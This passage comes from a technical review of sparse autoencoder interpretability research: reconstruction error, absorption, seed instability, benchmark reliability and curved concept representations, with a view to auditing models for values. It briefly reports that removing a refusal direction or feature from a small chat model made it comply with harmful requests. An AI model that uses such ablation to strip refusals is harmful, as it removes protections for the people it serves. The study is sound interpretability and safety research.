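They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one 16,000-feature dictionary. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, and the SAE for linear error left 54%. Linear error was easier to learn, as predicted, but the difference is small. If linear error were mostly a sparse sum of missing concepts, we might expect a new dictionary to explain more than half of it.

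The features from linear error also scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability. Engels and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each feature from examples, then use only the explanation to predict where the feature would be active. Such scores are weak evidence on their own. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on networks with random weights often get interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained networks.

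Running a model on rebuilt states makes it worse at predicting the next token. In another test, Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the rebuilt states, and each recovered a share of the lost performance roughly in proportion to its size. This shows that nonlinear error matters to the model's output, but not why. Adding it back would help whether it held information that the network uses or only cancelled a distortion that the SAE had introduced.

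The result that is hardest to explain as a fault of the tool came from using a stronger encoder. An SAE's encoder chooses the active features in a single step. Engels and colleagues replaced it with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that searches for a good combination from the same dictionary, and kept the number of active features the same. The total FVU fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear part barely changed, so poor choices by the encoder cannot be its main cause. The cause could still be the dictionary's vectors, or the limit on how many features may be active, since allowing more features did reduce the nonlinear part. It could also be the shape of the network's own representations, if some concepts follow curves that no small set of straight directions can reproduce. Of the three parts of dark matter, the nonlinear part is the hardest to attribute to either the network or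 the tool.

### Do SAE errors harm the network more than random errors?

In March 2024 Wes Gurnee tested how much SAE errors of a given size change the output of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. He replaced hidden states with their rebuilt versions, then with random points at the same distance from the original. The rebuilt states changed the model's next-token predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much as the random points did. He called the errors pathological. If he is right, SAEs make their mistakes in the directions that the network relies on, and a low FVU would mislead an auditor.

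Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argued that Gurnee's comparison was unfair because the random points were equally likely to lie in any direction. Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so a uniformly random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions points mostly where states hardly differ, and the model may barely respond to changes there. An SAE's error would look harmful by comparison even if it were an ordinary mixture of concepts.

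Choosing a better baseline took two attempts. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT-2*, generated random states with the same mean and covariance as real ones, then moved a hidden state x towards a target t:

x + α(t − x) = (1 − α)x + αt

The right-hand side shows the flaw that Lee and Heimersheim later pointed out. As α grows, the change adds something new but also weakens everything already in x, and weakening active concepts has a large effect on the output. An SAE error doesn't necessarily weaken them. Lee and Heimersheim therefore moved x along the difference between two other states, t₁ − t₂, which doesn't contain x. Under the linear representation hypothesis, this difference is itself a mixture of concept directions.

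Lee and Heimersheim ran about 2 million tokens through GPT-2 small and measured the change in output by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With the new baseline, SAE errors no longer looked unusual. At layer 6, the errors changed the predictions about as much as the mixtures of concepts did. The match varied considerably from layer to layer, and they don't explain why. Heimersheim has since added a note to his earlier report with Mendel, saying that he is less confident in its finding about sensitive directions.

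The reply does not show that the error is harmless, because an error no worse than a typical shift between states can still do harm. Typical shifts change the model's output. The result also fits with dark matter consisting of ordinary concepts, since a mixture of missing concepts should affect the model about as much as any other mixture.

There is also evidence that a list of active features leaves out something about real states. Heimersheim and Mendel found that pushing a real hidden state changes the output very little until the push reaches a certain size, as if the network corrected small errors. Random states have no such plateau. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial states from SAE features. When they matched statistical and geometric properties of the features in real states, the model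 responded to the artificial states more as it does to real ones, but the plateaus were still missing.

Averages over millions of tokens can also hide cases where the error matters a lot. Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues, in *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, studied how Gemma 2 2B chooses the verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the plural subject is far from the verb. They treated the error at each layer as a separate component and, in all but the last two layers, replaced it with its average over many sentences. On a scale where 1 is the intact model's performance and 0 is the performance with every component averaged, the score fell to 0.13. Restoring about 25 SAE features in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values raised it to about 0.8.

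So the error in earlier layers seems to contain material that later layers use to build features an SAE can find. Kutsyk and colleagues suspect that the network builds a feature over several layers, and that a dictionary trained on one layer misses the unfinished versions. A reader of their post suggested a simpler possibility, that removing the error leaves a state unlike any the later layers normally receive. Repeating the experiment with the linear and nonlinear errors separately, as the reader proposed, would test this. If only the nonlinear error matters, the simpler explanation becomes more likely.

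Kutsyk and colleagues also trained probes on the error alone, the part of the hidden state that the SAE had discarded. These probes could distinguish true statements about cities from false ones, and at first did so better than probes on the whole hidden state. When they trained both kinds of probe with a better method, the probes on the whole state did best.

### Features that are almost always on

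The dense component is the part of dark matter most likely to reflect how the network itself stores information. Some of it appears in SAEs as dense features, which are active on more than a tenth of tokens even though SAE training is meant to produce features that are rarely active. These features are hard to interpret from the texts that activate them, and many researchers suspected they were side effects of training.

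Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features come from SAE training or from the network, using layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense features from the hidden states and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features, though they should have reappeared if training alone produced them. Dense features still appeared when the same number of ordinary features was removed instead, so the density comes from the network.

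Many dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE's feature strengths cannot be negative, so it needs two features to represent a quantity that varies both ways along a line. An auditor who counted such a pair as two concepts would be mistaken, because both features represent the same quantity.

Sun and colleagues identified what many of the dense features track. Some follow the token's position in a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others favour words that begin with a particular letter. A small group lies in directions that have little direct effect on which word comes next, and some of those regulate how spread out the model's predictions are. They found that removing one of these directions changed the uncertainty of the predictions far more than removing random ones did.

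One group matters more for value concepts because the meaning of its features depends on the text. In one passage, a pair of opposite features at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model along this pair and asked a language model which side each continuation resembled. It found 4 per cent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same passage, and 71 per cent when they came from other passages. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a direction may work as a register that holds whichever topic is active, though they can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to describe. A researcher who looked for one fixed meaning would see a blurred concept, even though the direction clearly separated two topics within each passage.

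### Dictionaries trained on narrower text

Absent features are easier to attribute to the tool, because researchers can change the dictionary without changing the network. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, in which the dictionary missed things the model knew. The model could list all of London's boroughs, but a dictionary of 34 million features contained features for only about 60 per cent of them.

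O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on medical text, about 195,000 exam questions and research summaries containing some 50 million tokens. They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and compared the results with Gemma Scope SAEs of similar size. The medical SAEs explained 15 to 20 per cent more variance and distorted the model's predictions less. Their features included ones for infectious mononucleosis and loss of taste, while the Gemma Scope features the paper lists for comparison include ones for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

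They then repeated the measurements that Engels and colleagues had made. The medical SAEs left a smaller error, and linear regression could predict less of it. Both results are expected if narrower training adds missing features but does not remove introduced error. The results also mean that the dark matter in a general-purpose dictionary partly reflects how well its training text matches the test text, which has no bearing on how precisely the network represents medicine.

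### How much of a value contrast does the dictionary keep?

A value concept can be among the absent features in the same way. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) looked for the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, using general text for one and real chatbot conversations for the other.

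On chat data, the SAE trained on general text left 25% of the variance unexplained, and the SAE trained on chat left 19%. The two differed much more on the refusal direction, which a single feature from the chat SAE approximated better than 32 features from the general SAE combined. The closest feature in the general SAE responded to words like "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they occurred, while the chat SAE had a feature that was active mainly at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. Removing the chat SAE's feature from the model made it comply with harmful requests at least as often as removing the refusal direction itself did.

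Anyone who had only the general SAE might have concluded that the model has a crude concept of harm, one that reacts to alarming words but not to what the user is asking for. The network was the same in both cases, so the crudeness came from the SAE. The study covers only one very small model and one SAE per dataset, but its design isolates the tool as the cause better than most.

An SAE can lose the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts with only a small rise in FVU. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of each, and the two groups' average hidden states are a distance of 4 apart. The contrast then contributes 4²/4 = 4 to the total variance. If the total is 1,000, losing the contrast completely would raise FVU by only 0.004.

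Measuring the loss directly is simple. Write e for the reconstruction error, so that every hidden state is x = x̂ + e. Averages of sums are sums of averages, so the difference of means splits in the same way:

v = v̂ + vₑ

Here v̂ is the difference between the average rebuilt states for the two classes, and vₑ is the difference between the average errors. The share of the contrast that the dictionary keeps is then

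(v̂·v) / (v·v)

A value near 1 means the autoencoder preserves the contrast along its own direction, and a value of 0.3 means 70 per cent of it is in the dark matter. Kissane and colleagues measured both the cosine between v and v̂ and the squared size of vₑ relative to v. They needed the second measure because a rebuilt contrast with the right direction but a tenth of the right length would still have a cosine of 1.

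The check is especially useful for newer dictionaries, because differences in their training could change the mix of errors. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025, covers Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of up to a million features. For the chat versions of the models, the researchers fine-tuned the SAEs on the models' own answers to real user prompts, which should help the SAEs capture refusal. They also added a penalty on features that are active too often. Given what Sun and colleagues found, this could push some of the network's dense component out of the dictionary and into the error. We therefore can't assume the Gemma 2 figures apply, and the split into absent, linear and nonlinear error needs measuring again.

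An SAE could preserve the average difference between typical harmful and harmless prompts but lose whatever separates the borderline ones. A researcher can test for this by fitting one probe to the original states and another to the rebuilt ones, then comparing their scores on harmless prompts that look harmful. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports a similar result for another concept, a model's recognition that a question is answerable. Within a given kind of question, probes on Gemma 2's full hidden state outperformed SAE features.

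Neither comparison shows whether the model uses the part that the dictionary loses. To test this, a researcher could run the model on rebuilt states and count its refusals, then add back only the lost part of the contrast and count again. If refusals of harmful requests return to normal while answers to harmless ones stay the same, the missing precision was in the network.

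## If a dictionary breaks a value concept into unstable pieces, is the concept itself in pieces?

A dictionary can divide one concept among many features even when it reconstructs the hidden state well. *SAFER* (2025) looks for safety-related features in a reward model, which scores other models' answers during training. It selects the SAE features whose activity differs most between the preferred and rejected answers in a safety dataset, has GPT-4o rate each one's relevance to safety, and keeps those with the top rating as its "safety-related" set. The reward model may have no single concept of safety, only separate reactions to particular dangers, or the SAE may have divided a single concept, since its training doesn't require one feature per concept.

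### Splitting and absorption

In larger dictionaries, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "maths", which may become "algebra" and "geometry". Dishonesty might split in the same way into fraud, flattery and broken promises. Splitting need not mislead researchers, since the pieces together still cover the concept and researchers can find them all. Chanin and colleagues detect it by training a probe on one feature, then on two, and so on, and checking whether accuracy jumps.

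Absorption is more misleading because it leaves a general feature with hidden exceptions. Suppose a network has perpendicular, unit-length directions h for harm and p for poisoning, and that poisoning always comes with harm. The hidden state for a request to poison someone is then h + p. A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs two active features of strength 1, for a total of 2 in the sparsity penalty. If the SAE replaces p with the combined vector (h + p)/√2, it can rebuild the same state with a single feature of strength √2, which lowers the total to about 1.41. The harm feature then stays off for poisoning requests but still activates for other harmful ones.

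Training therefore favours a harm feature that is inactive on poisoning. An auditor who monitored that feature would see it activate on threats and fraud but not on poisoning. They might conclude that the network doesn't represent poisoning as harmful, although the harm direction is in the hidden state at full strength.

Chanin and colleagues produced this effect with four artificial concepts in 50 dimensions. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept occurred only alongside another, the SAE's feature for the more general concept stopped responding in cases where both were present, and the vector of its feature for the specific concept became the sum of both concepts' vectors.

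"A is for Absorption" used a task with clear answers, naming the first letter of a word. One SAE feature at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B identified words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead. The "short" feature's vector pointed only weakly along the S direction (a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's), but the feature was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature. The damage disappeared when the S component was first taken out of the feature's vector. The network therefore had the first-letter information and used it, and the gap was in the SAE.

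"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in SAEs with wider dictionaries and fewer active features. The paper warns that absorption makes single features unreliable for tracking bias or deception. It is less clear how strongly absorption affects value concepts, because their hierarchies are looser than those in spelling. The word "short" always starts with S, but a text about poison may be a label on a cleaning product, with no harmful intent. When the general concept is often absent, a vector that combines it with the specific concept reconstructs those cases badly, so there is less incentive for absorption.

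### Dictionaries of different sizes

If SAEs found a network's true units, a larger dictionary would add missing concepts and leave the existing ones unchanged. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), using eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2 small and two of 16,384 and 32,768 features for Gemma 2 2B. They added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones and measured the change in reconstruction error. Some features reduced the error because they captured information the smaller dictionary had missed, while others increased it because they duplicated what the smaller dictionary already had.

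Some of the duplicates resembled several of the smaller dictionary's features at once, which suggests they were combinations. Leask and colleagues illustrate why with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can learn six features and use two of them for a blue square, whereas a larger one can learn all nine combinations and use only one. For a value concept, the six features might be three acts (lying, theft and threats) and three places (home, work and school). A large dictionary could then have a feature for lying at work and another for lying at school but none for lying, even though the network would still have its direction for lying.

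They tested for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 feature vectors of a large dictionary. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. The second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the vectors, so the parts left out much of the vectors' content. Still, the parts resembled the features of smaller dictionaries. The number of pieces an SAE divides harm into therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

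### Runs that differ only in the random seed

A number called the seed sets the random weights from which an SAE starts training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the features of the two runs to make the matches as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. On Pythia 160M, a small research model, the runs shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 features. On Llama 3 8B, they shared 30 per cent of 131,072.

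Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a run's features appeared in no other run. Many of these were interpretable, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose quote the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and check that it "will never lie". If a feature for lying appears in one run but not the next, a list from a single run can't support that check.

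An unstable feature need not mean an unstable concept. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of a run's features reappeared in nearly every other run, and about 10 per cent in almost none. The unstable features mattered much less to reconstruction and to the model's predictions, and many responded to fragments of words. Their individual vectors changed from run to run, but the subspace they spanned together was largely reproducible.

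Suppose a network represents blame in a plane, with intent along one axis and severity along the other. Because feature strengths cannot be negative, a dictionary needs at least three vectors to reach every point in the plane. One run might place them at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both runs can rebuild every point exactly, but their nearest vectors are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none count as shared. Comparing single features would therefore suggest that the network has no stable concept of blame, even though comparing planes would show that both runs found the same one. A concept stored along a curve can fragment similarly, because each run may cover the curve with different straight pieces.

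Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this mechanism on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. The 80 features that pointed in general directions reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 that shared a plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They don't claim that all instability in real SAEs arises this way. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, a far smaller share of features was stable, so stability distinguished a trained network from an untrained one, which interpretability scores often fail to do.

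But a stable feature can still be wrong. SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features, yet they explained less variance than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of active features per token. Absorption can also be stable, since training favors it in every run.

### A test with 3,200 known concepts

Nobody has a list of a real network's concepts to check a dictionary against, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial hidden states from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. On average, 20 concepts were active at a time. They gave four SAE designs the right number of features and the right target for how many should be active, then counted how many of the true directions each recovered.

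In the simpler version, every concept occurred equally often, on 0.625 per cent of samples. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained roughly two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because its strict limit on active features leaves less room for alternative solutions.

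In the second version, concepts appeared at more realistic frequencies, from about 6 per cent of samples for the most common to about 3 in a million for the rarest. All four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent concepts.

A dictionary can miss so many concepts and still rebuild the states fairly well because rare concepts contribute little to the variance. Under the distribution in this test, the rarer half of the concepts account for less than 1 per cent of all concept occurrences. A concept that occurs once in 10,000 samples contributes about a two-hundredth as much to the variance as an equally strong one that occurs once in 50, so learning it reduces the reconstruction error very little. A concept like blackmail or betrayal of a confidence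 is probably rare in ordinary text, and a subtle one contributes even less because it is weak even when present.

The test may be harsher than real conditions because it packs concepts more tightly than a network could if it read them by dot products. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng estimate that reading 3,200 concepts this way, with 20 active, takes on the order of 3,000 dimensions, not 100. But the test is also easier than real conditions, because its concepts occur independently, with none of the hierarchies that cause absorption. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same designs on a separate synthetic benchmark with related concepts. TopK again came closest to the true directions, and the others did poorly despite explaining 77 to 89 per cent of the variance.

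### Dictionaries that are partly random

For real networks, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could learn only part of what an SAE normally learns. The frozen decoder kept its feature vectors at random values. The soft-frozen decoder could move each vector only slightly, keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. The frozen encoder kept the random weights that determine which texts activate each feature, so training could set only the thresholds and the decoder. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has found the network's concepts, these versions should do much worse.

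On several tests, partly random dictionaries did about as well as fully trained ones. In the main comparison, they scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. On probing, which tests how well a single feature identifies a topic or sentiment, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which tests whether swapping feature values can, for example, make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan without changing its other facts about Paris.

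The near-matches come from different baselines, as the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B show.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAEs on everything. Across two models and three layers, with three seeds each, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Training clearly helps, but less than their high scores suggest.

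Some features of the partly random dictionaries even had abstract meanings, including one for words that express kindness. But a soft-frozen vector is very unlikely to match any direction the network uses for kindness. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of 73,728 random vectors starting with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a given direction in 2,304 dimensions is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. A plausible label on a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network uses its vector. The kindness feature is also no evidence that the network lacks a direction for kindness, because randomising the dictionary doesn't change the network.

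They also found that an ordinary SAE's vectors stayed close to their random starting points early in training, even after reconstruction had nearly stopped improving. This could help explain why different seeds produce different features, though they didn't test the connection. TopK's advantage on artificial data did not carry over to Gemma, where partly random TopK SAEs also performed nearly as well as the trained one. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

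### How reliable are the benchmarks?

A small gap between a trained and a partly random dictionary could mean that the two are equally good, or that the test can't detect the difference. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), David Chanin, who led the absorption study, examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection, and reported that two of them fail basic checks.

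One of the two, spurious correlation removal, is relevant to bias. It trains a classifier on skewed data, such as data in which all the doctors are male, then removes the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the skew disappears. Chanin ran this test on artificial data with known concepts and included a perfect dictionary made of the true directions. At the default setting, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the test removed 500 features, SAEs that matched the true directions better tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64).

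The other test that failed, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether removing features for one class, such as a profession, leaves classifiers for the others intact. At the default setting, its scores had almost no correlation with dictionary quality (−0.03). With more features removed, the scores fell as the SAEs trained longer.

The remaining tests are noisier than researchers had assumed. Chanin reran each one on a fixed SAE for Gemma 2 2B and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to count as reliably different. For probing with one feature, the threshold was 0.035, slightly more than the gap between trained dictionaries (0.72) and partly random ones (0.69). He also trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 metrics could distinguish the variants with confidence, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. Apart from the reconstruction metrics,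 the most reliable test was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

Most interpretability tests weight every feature equally, although some features contribute much more to the reconstructed state than others. An SAE can therefore score well on average even if the features that matter most for explaining the model's behaviour mix concepts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared hundreds of SAEs and measured each feature's share of the total activity on a token. The features with the largest shares were less interpretable than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another.

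### How much does a missing feature prove?

Recovery rates make it possible to estimate how much an auditor learns from failing to find a feature. Suppose they start with even odds that a network has a concept of betrayal, and a dictionary then turns out to have no feature for it. Suppose also that a dictionary never produces such a feature when the network lacks the concept. If the dictionary recovers a share r of the concepts a network has, the probability that this network has the concept is now

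(1 − r) / (2 − r)

| Recovery rate in the synthetic test | Probability that the network has the concept |
|---|---|
| 8%, typical of three designs with realistic frequencies | 48% |
| 43%, TopK with realistic frequencies | 36% |
| 99.9%, TopK with equal frequencies | 0.1% |

In the first case, the auditor has learned almost nothing. For a rare concept the probability would be even closer to 50 per cent, because the dictionaries recovered mostly frequent ones. If dictionaries can also produce a betrayal feature when the network has no such concept, a missing feature is even weaker evidence that the network lacks the concept. The last row shows that recovery is possible when a tool's assumptions hold, and that a missing feature would then be strong evidence. But the assumptions were generous. The concepts were independent and equally common, and the dictionary was exactly the right size, which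 nobody can choose for a real network without knowing how many concepts it has.

A fragmented dictionary is also weak evidence that the concept itself is in pieces, because a dictionary can split a network's single concept of harm, absorb parts of it into other features, or combine it with other topics. Researchers could check more directly, without the dictionary, by training a probe on the original hidden states with several kinds of harmful request, such as fraud and threats, then testing it on a kind left out of training, such as poisoning. If the probe still works and matched harmless requests rule out a shared cue in the wording, the different kinds of harm share a direction that the dictionary had divided up. If the probe fails, the network may store them separately, or the probe may have learned something specific to fraud and threats.

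## Are concepts stored along curves that straight-line tools blur?

Probes and dictionaries both look for concepts along straight lines, in keeping with the linear representation hypothesis. A network might satisfy only half of that hypothesis, adding concepts together but storing some as circles or arcs. These tools would then flatten or split concepts that the network represents clearly.

The idea gained support in 2024, when Engels, Michaud and colleagues described circular concepts in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped features with similar vectors, and rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time. Some groups produced circles, with the days of the week around one and the months around another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used such circles to calculate which day falls a given number of days after another,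 and moving the hidden state around the circle changed the answer predictably.

A single direction can't represent the order of the days of the week, because they form a cycle in which Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday. But a circle lies in a plane, so two linear probes in different directions can together locate every point on it. Linear tools can therefore still capture a concept that a single probe can't.

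### Seven grades of wrongness on a half circle

The half circle of lies described earlier shows how much a projection onto one line can shrink the distance between concepts. Suppose a network places seven grades of wrongness, from a white lie (1) to murder (7), 30 degrees apart on a half circle of radius 1. Neighbouring grades are 0.52 apart. Their projections onto the diameter are 0.13 apart at the two ends and 0.50 apart in the middle.

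| Grade | Position along the diameter | Height above it | Grade predicted by a linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.4 |
| 2 | −0.87 | 0.50 | 1.7 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 0.87 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 6.3 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 6.6 |

The regression in the last column can use the whole plane but gives height no weight, because height rises and falls symmetrically and so has no linear relation to the grade. It explains 98 per cent of the variance in the grades, which most researchers would count as a success, but its predictions for the two gravest wrongs are only 0.35 apart, when they should be 1 apart.

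Real hidden states would scatter around these seven points. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction, a straight cut in the plane between any two neighbouring points puts 90 per cent of cases on the correct side. If the states are projected onto the diameter, the figure is 89 per cent for neighbours in the middle but 63 per cent for those at the ends. An auditor who looked only along the diameter would wrongly conclude that the network can hardly tell a very serious wrong from the most serious one.

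Adding a second linear reading, of height, removes the problem because the two numbers together give the angle, which gives the grade. A probe trained only on grades 6 and 7 would also work, since it would use the line that joins those two points. The problem comes from using one line for the whole scale.

A probe along one line also misses the difference between moderate wrongness and uncertainty. A message might be either a joke or a real death threat. If the network represents its uncertainty by averaging the states for grades 1 and 7, the result is the centre of the circle. The probe gives the centre a 4 because it has the same position along the diameter as grade 4, but the centre has height 0 and grade 4 has height 1. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines this kind of case for weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B. It uses 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight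 leaves" and locates the resulting hidden states relative to the ring of days and its centre.

Even if the grades lie on an arc, the blur could still be in the network, depending on what later layers use. If refusals depend only on the position along the diameter, the network blurs grades 6 and 7 just as the probe does. There is some reason to expect a network to use both dimensions. A neuron computes one dot product with the hidden state, and if the grades lay along a straight line, that product would always be largest at one of the ends. On the arc, the dot product with the position of grade 4 is 1 for grade 4, 0.87 for its neighbours and 0 at the ends, so a later layer can pick out a middle grade in one step.

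### How a dictionary represents a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, worked out what a dictionary would do with such shapes. They replace the directions in the linear representation hypothesis with manifolds, by which they mean curved, low-dimensional structures that hidden states appear to lie on:

x = the sum of fᵢ(mᵢ) over the few active concepts i

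Here mᵢ is a point on the manifold of concept i, such as Tuesday on the circle of days, and fᵢ places that manifold in the space of hidden states. If every manifold is a straight ray, the formula reduces to the original hypothesis. They call it a working model and say it is an open question whether real hidden states meet the strict mathematical definition of a manifold.

An SAE can capture a manifold or tile it. In capture, one small group of features covers the whole shape and is active at every point on it. In tiling, different features cover different regions. Tiling is called shattering when each region has its own feature and the features rarely overlap, and dilution when many overlapping, partly redundant features cover each region.

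The half circle shows what an auditor would see in each case. Like the plane of blame described earlier, the arc takes at least three vectors to cover, for instance one pointing to the mild end, one to the top and one to the grave end. Grade 6 is then 0.87 times the grave feature plus 0.50 times the top one, and grade 7 is the grave feature alone at strength 1. The grave feature rises by only 0.13 between them, so an auditor who looks only at that feature finds the same blur as with the one-line probe. Shattering would give seven clear features, one per grade, and none for wrongness itself. Dilution would give many features with overlapping ranges and no obvious boundaries.

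Bhalla and colleagues prove a condition that guarantees capture. Suppose a manifold lies in a flat space of k dimensions. The dictionary must contain k features that span this space, the reconstruction error must be small, and no two features in the dictionary may have a cosine (ignoring its sign) above some μ with

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

For a circle, k is 2 and μ must be below 0.33. For a shape that needs four dimensions, the limit is 0.14. Real dictionaries can easily exceed these limits. In the earlier absorption example, the harm feature and the combined harm-and-poisoning feature have a cosine of 0.71. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a dictionary that breaks it may still capture some shapes. The proof also assumes an idealised search for the active features instead of the trained encoder, and it allows features to have negative strengths.

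They then tested SAEs on artificial data made from 48 known manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres, spirals and straight segments, in a space of 128 dimensions. Each data point combined four of them. The SAEs captured the manifolds best when they could use about four features at a time. With fewer, unrelated manifolds had to share features, and with more, each manifold got redundant features. The test is easier than a real network in one respect, because the 48 manifolds need about 126 dimensions in total, so they almost fit without superposition.

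They trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of a real model, Llama-3.1-8B, and kept those that explained more than about 85 per cent of the variance. For each manifold, they added features one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed the shape. The fit kept improving well past the number of dimensions the shape needed, which is the sign of dilution. On the manifold for years, most SAEs had features for the last digit, each active for one year in every ten, alongside others for the decade. Someone inspecting one of these features alone would be unlikely to guess that it was part of a timeline.

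### How much does curvature explain?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that curvature explains several known failings of SAEs. Features would be unstable across training runs because many sets of pieces can cover the same curve, and single features would be hard to label because each covers only a fragment. Steering with single features would be brittle because a straight push leaves the curve. However, their steering experiment only moved hidden states along the curves and did not compare this with single-feature steering.

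Their evidence on instability comes from comparing SAEs of different designs. The feature vectors matched poorly from one SAE to another, and the features' activity on random text matched only slightly better. But within one manifold at a time, the arrangement of the points matched closely across SAEs. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features span a reproducible subspace.

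However, the argument only requires a concept to have more than one dimension, not to be curved. The plane of blame, for example, was flat. Any two dictionaries that reconstruct the hidden states accurately must also reproduce the same arrangement of points, whether or not the points lie on a curve. Bhalla and colleagues also don't estimate how many of a dictionary's unstable features belong to manifolds. Many of the unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found responded to word fragments, which are unlikely to form a graded scale.

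Dictionaries also fail where nothing is curved, as with absorption and Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Curvature may account for some of the nonlinear reconstruction error, but when *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) added interactions between features to an SAE, the linear interactions produced 95.5 per cent of the improvement.

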